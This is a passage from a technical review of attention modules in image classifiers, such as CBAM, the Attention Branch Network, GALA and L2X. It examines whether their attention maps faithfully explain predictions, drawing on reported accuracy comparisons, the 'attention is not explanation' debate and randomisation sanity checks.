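In *CNNtention*, Kapila, Glattki and Rathi (2024) used this for self-attention, which computes each location's new features by comparing it with all other locations. They inserted modules between the stages of a 20-layer ResNet and found training unstable until they added a skip connection around each module. Adding the factor $w$ raised validation accuracy from 88.00% to 90.01%. Because $w$ starts at zero, the parameters inside the module receive no gradient at the first training step, but $w$ does. The drawback for explanation is that even after training, $x$ reaches the next layer at full strength whatever $A(x)$ contains.

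### Freezing and training

Freezing everything except the module keeps the map tied to the original classifier. This includes the running averages in batch normalisation layers, which otherwise keep updating during training and change the features even when the weights are fixed.

A task with new classes needs a new head, which must be trained along with the module. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues first kept the ImageNet-pretrained backbone frozen for up to 100 passes over the data. They then unfroze part of it, with an unfreeze ratio of 0.3, and trained for up to 120 more passes at a learning rate a hundred times lower. This lets the new layers stabilize before their gradients can disrupt the pretrained weights. Pedro and Oliveira also used a lower rate for pretrained networks, fine-tuning them at 0.001 compared with 0.1 for networks with random starting weights.

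Unfreezing more layers is risky when images are few. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues adapted their networks to 180 leaf images from one orchard, keeping a fifth of them (fewer than 40) for testing. With CBAM in EfficientNetB3, training only the head gave 81% accuracy and training all layers gave 95%. With CBAM in InceptionV3, the same change lowered accuracy from 81% to 43%. Each test image counts for almost three percentage points, but a 38-point drop is more than noise.

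Training then uses only the class labels, in the hope that the map will single out the object as a side effect. The loss compares the predicted class with the right one and has no term that depends on where the object is or penalises weight on the background. If the head can classify well from evenly weighted features, an even map is a good solution to the training problem.

### From weights to a picture

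CBAM's spatial map can be drawn directly. BAM's weights are $\sigma(c_k + s_i)$, where $c_k$ is the channel score and $s_i$ is the location score. These weights differ by channel, so they have to be averaged across channels to produce a single picture.

Suppose an object location scores +2, a background location scores −2, and two channels score 0 and +6. In the first channel, the weights are 0.88 for the object and 0.12 for the background. In the second, they are nearly equal, at 0.9997 and 0.98. The average map shows 0.94 and 0.55, a contrast that occurs in neither channel. If the class depends mostly on the second channel, the module has hardly changed the evidence for it, despite the contrast in the map.

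Averaging preserves the order of the locations because every channel shares the same $s_i$. Plotting $s_i$ directly avoids the blending but leaves out the channel scores, which determine how much difference a location score makes.

The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, so any detail finer than one location's patch of pixels comes from the interpolation.

Many plotting routines stretch the colour scale to fit each map's own minimum and maximum, which makes weights between 0.49 and 0.51 look as decisive as weights between 0.05 and 0.95. Park and colleagues avoided this by normalising with statistics from the whole training set. Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, coloured each weight by its ratio to a uniform weight, on a fixed scale from 0.25 to 4, so a map with nearly equal weights looks nearly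 uniform.

### How much background gets through

Even a sharp, accurately coloured map can mislead about what the later layers received, because the picture of $M$ looks the same whichever formula the network uses to apply it. If a map gives the object a weight of 0.95 and the background 0.05, BAM's formula multiplies their features by 1.95 and 1.05, so the background still passes at 54% of the object's strength. Under plain multiplication, the weighted features replace the originals, which favours the object 19 to 1. Kim and Bansal (2020) use plain multiplication in a driving model and draw its weights as a heatmap.

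The area of the background makes the difference larger. Suppose the object fills 9 of 49 locations, the background fills the other 40, all features are equally strong, and a pooling layer adds them up:

| Weighting | Object | Background | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 40 | 82% |
| BAM, $F(1+M)$ | 9 × 1.95 = 17.55 | 40 × 1.05 = 42 | 71% |
| Plain, $F \cdot M$ | 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 | 40 × 0.05 = 2 | 19% |

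With BAM's formula, most of the pooled signal still comes from locations that the map marks as ignored. Plain multiplication lowers that share to nearly a fifth, which remains because the many small background weights add up. Three BAMs in a row with the same weights would raise the ratio to about 6.4 to 1 if the layers between them kept the proportions, but convolutions generally don't.

### Accuracy with and without the module

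Three studies trained networks with and without CBAM and can serve as approximate matched comparisons. Only the peach-leaf study inserted the module into networks that had been pretrained without it. Kapila and colleagues started from random weights. Pedro and Oliveira trained networks to classify skin lesions into seven classes, first from random weights and then from ImageNet weights that other researchers had released for a ResNet-50 that already contained the module. They report balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes.

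| Study and network | Starting weights | Without CBAM | With CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapila and colleagues, ResNet-20 | Random | 90.96% | 91.32% |
| Pedro and Oliveira, ResNet-50 | Random | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Pedro and Oliveira, ResNet-50 | Pretrained with the module | 64.7% | 59.5% |
| Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues, EfficientNetB3 | Pretrained, module added later | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues, InceptionV3 | Pretrained, module added later | 89.4% | 91.2% |
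| Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues, EfficientNetB5 | Pretrained, module added later | 91.9% | 93.3% |

In the skin-lesion experiments, CBAM helped a network with random weights but hurt a pretrained one by 5.2 points on average over three runs, with a standard deviation between runs of about 2. One possible reason is that the released weights came from different training recipes, so the baseline wasn't fully matched. Of the five modules Pedro and Oliveira tested with pretraining, only one, a form of channel attention, beat the plain network, and its lead of 1.5 points was within the spread between runs.

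The peach leaf test set was a fifth of the 1,366 images, so InceptionV3's gain of 1.8 points is about five images. The two EfficientNetB5 models also differ in image size, which is 192 pixels without CBAM and 224 with it. CBAM did improve all three networks' macro F1, a score that counts rare classes as much as common ones, by 0.012 to 0.029.

The gain disappeared when Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues applied the networks to the orchard images without retraining. The three networks with CBAM lost 0.26 of macro F1 on average, while the same three without it lost about 0.11. They suggest that CBAM increased reliance on cues particular to the training images. Attention that had learned to favour the damaged part of a leaf should have made the networks less sensitive to such a change.

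There is less evidence for the older networks. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues also trained VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but only without CBAM. They cite a 2024 conference paper by Gök, Yurdakul and Tasdemir that reports gains from CBAM in VGG16, InceptionV3 and MobileNet on tomato leaves, but they warn against expecting the same elsewhere. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Xception with CBAM, but its list of six models doesn't include these three without CBAM, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

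The baseline in *CNNtention* is weaker than it appears in the results table, because Kapila and colleagues tuned the attention models separately but trained the plain ResNet-20 with the settings from the original ResNet paper. CBAM classified 36 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly than the plain network did, and it did worse on MNIST (98.00% against 98.52%). These results don't justify the paper's conclusion that convolutional networks learn better with attention. Kapila and colleagues leave freezing the baseline and training only the attention to future work.

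These accuracy figures don't measure whether the module's map is faithful, and the studies rarely examine that map. Kapila and colleagues, Pedro and Oliveira, and Gupta and Gupta all illustrate their networks with Grad-CAM, which works without such a module.

### Following the features through BAM and CBAM

Liao and colleagues looked at the layers in between, using the pretrained ResNet-50 weights that the BAM and CBAM researchers had released. The module was present throughout pretraining, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone inserts one later.

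Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow addresses a problem with applying Grad-CAM to inner layers. An inner feature map contains many values that later layers, such as max pooling and ReLU, discard. The method starts at the last feature map and works backwards, reconstructing each layer's input from its output, which removes the discarded values. It then weights the remaining values using gradients of the class score and sums over channels. At the last layer, the result is identical to Grad-CAM's.

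Reversing a convolution is the delicate step. When a layer has more outputs than inputs, Liao and colleagues keep only as many outputs as there are inputs and solve the resulting linear equations. This requires the kept outputs to be linearly independent, which the layer's shape doesn't guarantee.

In the plain ResNet-50, early maps mark the object's edges and scattered bits of background. Deeper maps gradually cover the whole body while the background fades. With CBAM, the marked area spreads more widely and later covers more parts of the object. With BAM, the marked area breaks up in the eight layers that Liao and colleagues label "layer 2", then extends to further parts such as the head. Because the last layer's maps look similar in all three networks, Liao and colleagues conclude that the modules' effect is visible only in earlier layers.

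That conclusion rests on one example image per network. The plain ResNet-50 also came from a different release, with a reported accuracy of 79.26%, above the 75.44% baseline in the module papers. Some of the inner differences may therefore come from better training of the plain network. The maps trace the features that led to the class score, so they can't confirm that a location with a low BAM weight was unimportant.

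### Attention that stays close to uniform

Côté measured more directly how unevenly a trained module distributes its weights, and whether the unevenness matters. The task was to identify 20 tree species from 23,271 photographs of bark. A ConvNeXt-V2 network pretrained on ImageNet turned each square patch of a photograph into a feature vector $h_i$. A new attention module gave the patches weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and a linear head classified the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. The network processed each patch separately, so the weights apply to patches instead of locations on one feature map, and no information can pass between patches before the weighting.

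To measure the spread, Côté used the entropy of the weights:

$$\text{effective fraction} = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i\right)}{N}.$$

The value is 1 when all $N$ patches have equal weight and $1/N$ when one patch has all the weight. The value was 70.7% with patches 160 pixels wide and 99.0% with 512-pixel patches, where the module had learned to compute an ordinary average.

Côté then replaced the learned weights with equal ones in the trained model and measured accuracy again. It fell by 0.88 percentage points with 160-pixel patches and by 0.02 with 512-pixel patches. The same check is easy to run on any inserted module. If accuracy barely changes when every location gets the average weight, the network can classify well without the pattern in the map, even if that pattern looks sensible.

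The network's weights at the start of attention training made a large difference. At 224 pixels, Côté compared two schedules that both began with ImageNet weights. In one, the network learned to classify single patches of bark before training together with the attention module. In the other, the attention model trained on whole photographs from the start. The effective fraction was 89.3% with the extra stage and 50.6% without it, and equal attention weights lowered performance by 0.48 and 1.46 points respectively. Côté attributes this to better patch features, which leave less for attention to do. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for anyone who adds a module to a good classifier to obtain a map, because the better the classifier, the less training pushes the map to be uneven.

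Bark is an extreme case because the photographs are framed tightly on the trunk, so nearly every patch shows usable evidence. A photograph of a small bird against a large sky has much more for a module to suppress. But the less uniform bark maps weren't informative either. Côté drew them for four species using the model with the most concentrated attention, and the patches with higher weights formed no consistent pattern that could be linked to features of the bark.

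## Attention trained to serve as the explanation, 2018 to 2019

Training a module only on class labels does little to make its attention map informative, as the bark photographs showed. In 2018 and 2019, several groups made an informative map one of their aims. Some blocked the paths that let information bypass the module, and others added a training signal specifically for the map.

### A head that receives only weighted features

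Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, rebuilt VGG so that its head receives nothing but weighted local features. An ordinary VGG condenses the last feature map into one global vector $g$ and classifies that. Jetley and colleagues keep $g$, but use it only to compute weights. They take the feature vector $f(i)$ at each location of an earlier layer, compute a score $c(i)$ for its compatibility with $g$, and turn the scores into weights with a softmax:

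$$a(i) = \frac{e^{c(i)}}{\sum_j e^{c(j)}}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a(i)\, f(i).$$

The head then receives $g_a$ in place of $g$. The largest version applies attention at three depths (the 7th, 10th and 13th layers) and concatenates the three resulting vectors before a linear head. Features reach the head only through the attention weights, so each class score is exactly a sum of weights times local scores. However, softmax weights never reach zero, and each feature vector still depends on pixels around its own patch.

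Jetley and colleagues tried two formulas for the compatibility score:

$$c(i) = \langle u,\, f(i) + g \rangle \qquad \text{or} \qquad c(i) = \langle f(i),\, g \rangle.$$

In the first formula, $u$ is a learned vector. To test how much $g$ affects attention, they computed it from a picture centred on one object and took the local features from a more cluttered picture with an object of the same kind. With the second formula, attention rose at locations related to the first picture's object. With the first formula, the map didn't change, which they attribute to the values of $g$ often being a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than those of the local features.

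A stronger reason follows from the formula, which splits into $\langle u, f(i)\rangle + \langle u, g\rangle$, where the second term is the same at every location. Adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output, so $g$ cancels out whatever its size. The layers that only compute $g$ therefore get no gradient from the classification loss, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps shrinking them. That would explain why $g$ was so small. The map in this version shows where features match one fixed template, $u$, whatever the class. This version was still the more accurate one in most comparisons, and a global vector also failed when researchers tried one in a later module.

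On CIFAR-100, attention at two depths lowered VGG's error from 30.62% to 23.19%. The two networks differ in more than attention, because Jetley and colleagues also added two convolutional layers and moved two pooling layers later in the network, which gives finer feature maps. Progressive attention, an older mechanism that they built into the same altered network, had an error of 24.35%, so the choice of attention mechanism accounts for only about a point of the difference. In a 164-layer ResNet, attention raised the error by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. Jetley and colleagues suggest that a ResNet's shortcuts may already do much the same job. Yet when they used the CIFAR-10 networks as fixed feature extractors for the object photographs in Caltech-101, the ResNet with attention reached 68.11% accuracy and the plain one 49.89%.

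They also thresholded the maps and measured their overlap with outlines of aeroplanes, cars and horses. A network with attention at three depths, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 48%, 61% and 41% respectively, while a VGG rebuilt for CAM reached 10%, 20% and 30%. But two older methods that mark conspicuous regions without any classifier did better on two of the classes, one reaching 52% for aeroplanes and the other 47% for horses. Because these methods don't use the network, their high overlap can't reflect its decisions.

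### The Attention Branch Network

In *Attention Branch Network*, Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2019) trained the attention map with its own loss. They split an existing classifier before its last stage. The first part extracts features and passes them to two branches.

The attention branch is a small classifier in the style of CAM. In a ResNet, it has its own residual stage, which keeps the full 14 × 14 grid for ImageNet images, and a 1 × 1 convolution that produces one map per class. Averaging each class map over all locations gives a class score, and a loss $L_{att}$ compares these scores with the correct label. Another 1 × 1 convolution combines the class maps into one, and a sigmoid turns the result into the attention map $M$. The perception branch is the rest of the original classifier. It receives the features weighted by $M$ and makes the final prediction, with its own loss $L_{per}$.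 Training minimises $L_{att} + L_{per}$.

Unlike the training of BAM and CBAM, this encourages the map to mark evidence for the classes. But the map comes from one classifier and the prediction from another, and the two can disagree. Blending the class maps into one also removes the link to any particular class. And since the attention branch classifies the image itself, the pattern of attention weights could convey its predicted class to the perception branch, a known problem with learned masks.

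Fukui and colleagues compared the two usual ways of applying the map on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Unmodified | $F \cdot M$ | $F(1+M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 31.47% | 30.61% | 30.46% |
| ResNet-32 | 30.13% | 28.34% | 27.91% |
| ResNet-44 | 25.90% | 24.83% | 25.59% |
| ResNet-56 | 25.61% | 24.22% | 24.07% |
| ResNet-110 | 24.14% | 23.28% | 22.82% |

Plain multiplication had badly degraded the deep Residual Attention Network, but here it improved on the unmodified network every time. Fukui and colleagues take this as a sign that their map marks the right regions. A simpler explanation is that their network multiplies only once, so the features don't shrink from stage to stage. They chose $F(1+M)$ as the default because it was slightly more accurate in four of the five networks. This was a poor choice for explanation, because it gave up real suppression of the background for less than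 half a point of accuracy.

With the attention branch added, ResNet-152's error on ImageNet fell from 22.19% to 21.37%, and that of VGG-16 with batch normalisation fell from 26.24% to 25.55%. Fukui and colleagues trained these baselines themselves, but some of their other comparisons use errors from earlier papers, including the largest gain on CIFAR-10, from 6.43% to 4.91%. Even the retrained baselines lack the attention branch's extra layers and second loss, so the gain may not come from the attention map.

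The evidence for the maps consists of example pictures, one of which shows an Australian terrier with a seat belt. The unmodified ResNet-152 predicted "seat belt" with a probability of 0.66, while the Attention Branch Network predicted the terrier with 0.99. Its map highlights both objects, so it can't show why the network predicted the terrier rather than the seat belt.

### Editing the map by hand

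Because the Attention Branch Network has a single attention map, a person can redraw it and run the perception branch again. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019), Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the network had misclassified. In one case, they erased the attention on a football and added it to a dalmatian, and the prediction changed from "soccer ball" to "dalmatian".

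This intervention shows that the map can affect the decision. Editing corrected 168 of the 1,000 predictions, lowering the top-1 error from 100% to 83.2%. If the network used the default formula, an edit could change the balance between two locations by at most a factor of four, from 2:1 to 1:2, which may be why most edits failed. The experiment also had no control with random edits. The correct class was already among the top five for 81% of these images, and some of those predictions might have become correct after any disturbance.

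Mitsuhara and colleagues then trained the network to draw such maps itself. They froze the feature extractor and fine-tuned both branches with an added loss,

$$L_{map} = \gamma\, \lVert M' - M \rVert_2,$$

where $M'$ is the edited map and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 maps from the 100 classes with the lowest accuracy. Error on those classes fell from 31.16% to 30.88%, which is 14 of 5,000 validation images. On bird photographs, human maps helped a ResNet-50 trained from scratch much more (31.68% to 37.42% accuracy) than one pretrained on ImageNet (71.68% to 72.07%). On 201 retinal photographs with disease regions outlined by doctors, accuracy rose from 97.22% to 99.17%, or about four images.

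The study also directly compares a built-in map with Grad-CAM, which few studies do. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Data and backbone | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Attention branch | After editing | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Attention branch | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 0.0719 | 0.1560 | 0.1039 | 0.3729 | 0.3633 | 0.4995 |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 0.1329 | 0.0920 | 0.0778 | 0.4784 | 0.5734 | 0.5842 |
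| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.1480 | 0.0706 | 0.0564 | 0.3973 | 0.6330 | 0.6828 |
| Retinas, ResNet-18 | 0.3058 | 0.4201 | 0.2732 | 0.6201 | 0.6028 | 0.8704 |
| Retinas, ResNet-34 | 0.2958 | 0.3900 | 0.2978 | 0.7085 | 0.6878 | 0.8832 |
| Retinas, ResNet-50 | 0.2854 | 0.3844 | 0.3102 | 0.7465 | 0.6524 | 0.8923 |

Before fine-tuning on edited maps, the built-in map did worse than Grad-CAM in four of six comparisons on both the insertion and deletion tests. Afterwards it did better in all six insertion comparisons but only three of the deletion ones. Mitsuhara and colleagues conclude that their maps score better than conventional ones, which overstates the deletion results. Fine-tuning also changed the classifier. Because both tests measure class probabilities, an increase in the network's confidence can change the score even if its map is no more faithful.

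### Training attention on human clicks

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected human maps on a larger scale with an online game, ClickMe. A player saw an ImageNet picture and its class name and painted over the parts that seemed most useful for recognising the object. A neural network received only the painted parts, in patches roughly double the size of the player's, and the round ended when it recognised the object or after seven seconds. The game produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images. To check the maps, Linsley and colleagues briefly showed people partly masked pictures and asked whether each picture contained an animal. Accuracy reached its ceiling when the most-painted 6% of the pixels were visible.

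Their module, called GALA for "global and local attention", combines a channel score $g_k$, computed as in squeeze-and-excitation, with a location score $s_i$:

$$A_k(i) = \tanh\big(\alpha_k (g_k + s_i) + \mu_k\, g_k s_i\big).$$

The learned numbers $\alpha_k$ and $\mu_k$ control how much each channel adds the two scores and how much it multiplies them. Six of these modules are placed in the residual blocks of a ResNet-50, each just before the shortcut joins. An extra loss compares the click map with the strength of $A$ at each location. Linsley and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on the ClickMe images. Agreement with the click maps is a rank correlation, scaled so that 100 equals the average agreement between two people.

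| Network | Top-1 error | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 43.61 |
| ResNet-50, click loss on its features | 61.32% | 31.18 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 66.17% | 64.36 |
| GALA, class labels only | 53.90% | 64.21 |
| GALA, boxes drawn around the clicks | 58.14% | 76.42 |
| GALA, click maps | 49.29% | 88.56 |

Two people's maps for two unrelated pictures would score about 31 on this scale, presumably because people tend to paint near the middle. The errors are high because the training set was small. When GALA was trained on all of ImageNet, with click maps for 16% of the images, the click loss lowered its error from 27.28% to 26.17%. On 2,055 photographs from the COCO data set, the overlap between GALA's map and the object's outline rose from 0.03 to 0.26.

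### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

The click maps helped GALA classify, but they don't show that its attention map is faithful. The players marked what they considered important, without knowing what GALA relied on. A loss pushed the attention map towards their marks, so the high agreement between the two shows mainly that the training worked. A network could achieve a low loss by reproducing the clicks in its attention map while its later layers used other information.

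In GALA, the classifier can use locations that the map doesn't mark, because a shortcut carries the features of every location past the module. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) also allows negative weights, which reverse a feature's sign. Linsley and colleagues draw the map from the length of the weight vector at each location, so a location whose weights are all −0.9 looks the same as one whose weights are all +0.9. Like GALA, the Attention Branch Network's default formula lets features from unmarked locations through.

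Agreement and accuracy don't always rise together. Training GALA on boxes raised its agreement from 64 to 76, but also raised its error by more than four points. Squeeze-and-excitation had much higher agreement with people than the plain ResNet-50, but made more errors. Mitsuhara and colleagues' editing experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness, because they changed the map and observed the prediction.

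### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers in language processing were debating the same issue. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word, compute a vector for each word, and classify a weighted average of the vectors. First, they found that the attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient or the effect of leaving the word out. Second, they found that very different attention weights could give almost the same prediction. They showed this by shuffling a trained model's attention weights and by searching, for each text, for the most different weights that kept the output nearly constant. They argued that if several sets of weights fit the same prediction, none of them is a faithful explanation.

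Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but dispute what the second one proves. The model computes its weights with trained parameters, and Jain and Wallace replaced them with numbers that no trained model had produced. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore searched for a whole model that gives the same predictions with different attention. They trained it to minimise

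$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_a \,\Vert\, a_b),$$

where the first term measures how far the predictions of the new model ($a$) differ from those of the original ($b$), the second measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such models exist. On four data sets, they moved the weights more than halfway to the maximum possible difference, while the predicted probabilities changed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. But the differences were smaller than the ones that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

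Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights contain useful information by training a simpler network with attention weights fixed in advance. This network processes each word without its context. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Data set | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original model's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
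|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four data sets. The adversary's weights did worse than the original ones on three of them, and worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The learned weights therefore aren't arbitrary. On two sets of news articles, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both sets from the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their own adversaries should make anyone who wants a single faithful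 explanation cautious.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute. It tests its model's attention by removing the highest-weighted sentences from a legal case and checking whether the prediction changes.

### From words to image locations

The argument from alternative weights also applies to images. For a pooled linear head with 49 locations and 10 classes, keeping every class score fixed and the weights summing to one imposes 11 linear conditions on the 49 weights. The weights can therefore change in at least 38 independent directions without changing any score. For example, if two locations contain identical patches of fur, weight can move from one to the other. With 1,000 classes, usually no other set of weights gives exactly the same scores, but many give the same top class.

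The actual map is still a true record of the computation, because the network did multiply the features by those weights. If a location's weight is exactly zero and its features have no other route to the head, the head did not receive them, even if a different mask gives the same result. The objection does refute the stronger claim that the decision needed the marked locations or that the unmarked ones held no evidence.

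The weak correlation with other importance measures also carries over, but with a linear head the remedy is to replace each weight with the location's contribution, $a(i) M_c(i)$, which is exactly what the class score loses when the location is dropped from the weighted sum. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a similar result for text, an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. For a linear head, the gradient of the class score with respect to $a(i)$ is $M_c(i)$, so this is the same product. With convolutional layers after the module, as in the Attention Branch Network, the product only approximates the location's contribution.

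Attention weights are hard to interpret in both language and image models because the vectors they weight include context. A recurrent network's vector for one word contains information about neighbouring words, and a late feature vector in an image classifier can draw on nearly the whole image. Wiegreffe and Pinter's check, which makes all the attention weights equal, also works on image classifiers, as Côté's experiment with bark photographs showed. Jetley, Fukui, Linsley and their colleagues compare their networks with ones that lack the attention module, which doesn't test whether the pattern in the attention map matters.

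*Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who question the need for faithful attention when other methods already measure importance. For images, an attention map of zeros and ones can guarantee that the head did not use the features at any location the map gives zero. No post hoc map can guarantee this, and neither can the soft attention maps of 2018 and 2019. *BR-NPA*, an attention design for image classifiers, addresses the dispute but relies on deletion and insertion tests, on which it reports better scores than Grad-CAM and RISE.

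### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests for post hoc maps. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the same architecture on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change, because the network lacks what the original network learned about the classes. An edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produces images similar to many of these maps.

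*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM among the several methods that failed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed, and for some of the others the numerical measures detected a change that was hard to see in the pictures. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

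The outcome for an attention map depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising the module or the layers before it changes the map and, through it, the prediction. Randomising only the layers after the module leaves the map unchanged, because the network computes the map first. In the Attention Branch Network, the map would still mark the dog even if the entire perception branch were random. So the map depends on the trained network but carries no information about how the later layers use the features. Multiplying the attention weights by the local scores of a linear head fixes this, since those scores change with the head. Built-in maps can pass the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights of HiT, an image transformer, changed its maps substantially.

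The test with shuffled labels would be especially revealing for maps trained on human marks. A network trained with shuffled class labels and an unchanged click loss would probably still learn to reproduce the clicks, so its map would look sensible even though its class predictions were worthless.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test also depend on the choice of images. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed because it marked the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Such pictures would also suit tests of attention modules, because the tester knows which object holds the evidence. When a picture has a single object in the middle, a map that merely favours the centre can look as good as one that finds the object.

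## Selecting the regions to be used, from L2X to bounded logit attention, 2018 to 2022

A mask of zeros and ones can exclude locations from the decision completely, but gradient descent can't train it directly. "Learning to explain" (L2X, 2018) and bounded logit attention (BLA, 2021) therefore train with soft weights and switch to a mask afterwards. L2X keeps a fixed number of patches of the input image, while BLA selects locations in the last feature map and can keep a different number for each image.

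### L2X: keeping k patches

To explain a finished classifier, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, look for the few features of an input that best predict the classifier's answer. For an image, the features are square patches. A selector network scores the patches and keeps a set $S$ of $k$ of them, where the user fixes $k$ in advance. Training should make the kept patches $X_S$ as informative as possible about the classifier's output $Y$:

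$$\max\ I(X_S; Y).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the patches reduces uncertainty about the output. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would choose, for each image $x$, the set that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(Y \mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right].$$

The logarithm is large when the classifier's answer would surprise someone who had seen only the patches, so the best set of patches is the one that makes the answer easiest to guess.

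This criterion scores patches as a group, which matters when a feature is useful only in combination with others. In one of Chen and colleagues' artificial data sets, each example consists of ten random numbers and the class depends on the product of the first two, so neither number helps to predict the class without the other. L2X found the pair, as did two established post hoc methods, SHAP and DeepLIFT. In another data set, the relevant numbers change from one example to the next, and L2X ranked them better than all five methods it was compared with.

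An ordinary classifier cannot compute $P(Y \mid x_S)$ because it takes a whole image as input. L2X therefore trains a second network to predict the classifier's output from the image with the unselected patches set to zero. The average log-probability that this network assigns to the output is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information. L2X trains the selector and the second network together to raise this bound.

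Strictly speaking, the selected patches explain the second network. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this network as a surrogate trained to match the original classifier, and shows that the mutual-information interpretation holds only if the classifier outputs exactly the right probabilities for whole images and the surrogate does the same for masked ones. The same design can also produce a built-in explanation. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) points out that a separate selector can either explain a pretrained predictor or be trained together with a new one. In the second case, the network that receives the masked images is the classifier itself.

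### The Gumbel-softmax approximation

There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, too many to try for every training image. L2X instead samples a choice, using a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) for training networks that contain random choices.

Suppose a selector gives three patches the probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. One way to sample a patch is to draw a random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ for each, with $u_i$ uniform between zero and one, and take the patch with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This is known as the Gumbel-max trick, and it picks each patch with exactly the probability $p_i$. The randomness now comes from numbers that don't depend on the network, but picking the largest is still a jump. Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

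$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

If the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, the second patch is chosen. At $\tau = 1$ the soft sample is (0.30, 0.55, 0.15), and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.003, 0.997, 0.000), which is close to choosing the second patch alone. The soft sample changes smoothly with $p$, so gradients can flow back to the selector. At low temperatures, however, the gradients vary widely from one sample to the next. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, while Chen and colleagues keep it at 0.1 throughout.

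The older alternative, often called REINFORCE, samples a real choice and makes it more likely if the result was good. Its gradients are right on average but very noisy. Jang and colleagues compared the two on predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from its upper half, using a network that makes 20 ten-way random choices. Gumbel-softmax reached a test loss of 59.0 and REINFORCE 73.1. A "straight-through" variant, which uses a real choice in the forward pass and the soft gradient only in the backward pass, reached 59.7. Neither L2X nor BLA uses this variant, so in both, the layers after the selection train on inputs that differ from those they get after training.

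L2X needs $k$ patches instead of one, so it draws $k$ soft samples independently and takes the largest value at each patch. The draws can pick the same patch. If $k = 4$ and the selector gives one patch a probability of 0.9, all four draws land on it about two thirds of the time, and the second network then receives little more than that patch. After training, L2X adds no noise and keeps the $k$ patches with the highest scores.

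### What four patches of a digit preserve

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, with 11,982 for training and 1,984 for testing. They divided each 28 × 28 image into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and L2X selected four. The classifier they explained was a small convolutional network that classified 99.7% of the test images correctly. Given only the selected patches, with the rest set to zero, the network predicted the same digit as it did from the whole image in 95.8% of cases. They call this measure post-hoc accuracy.

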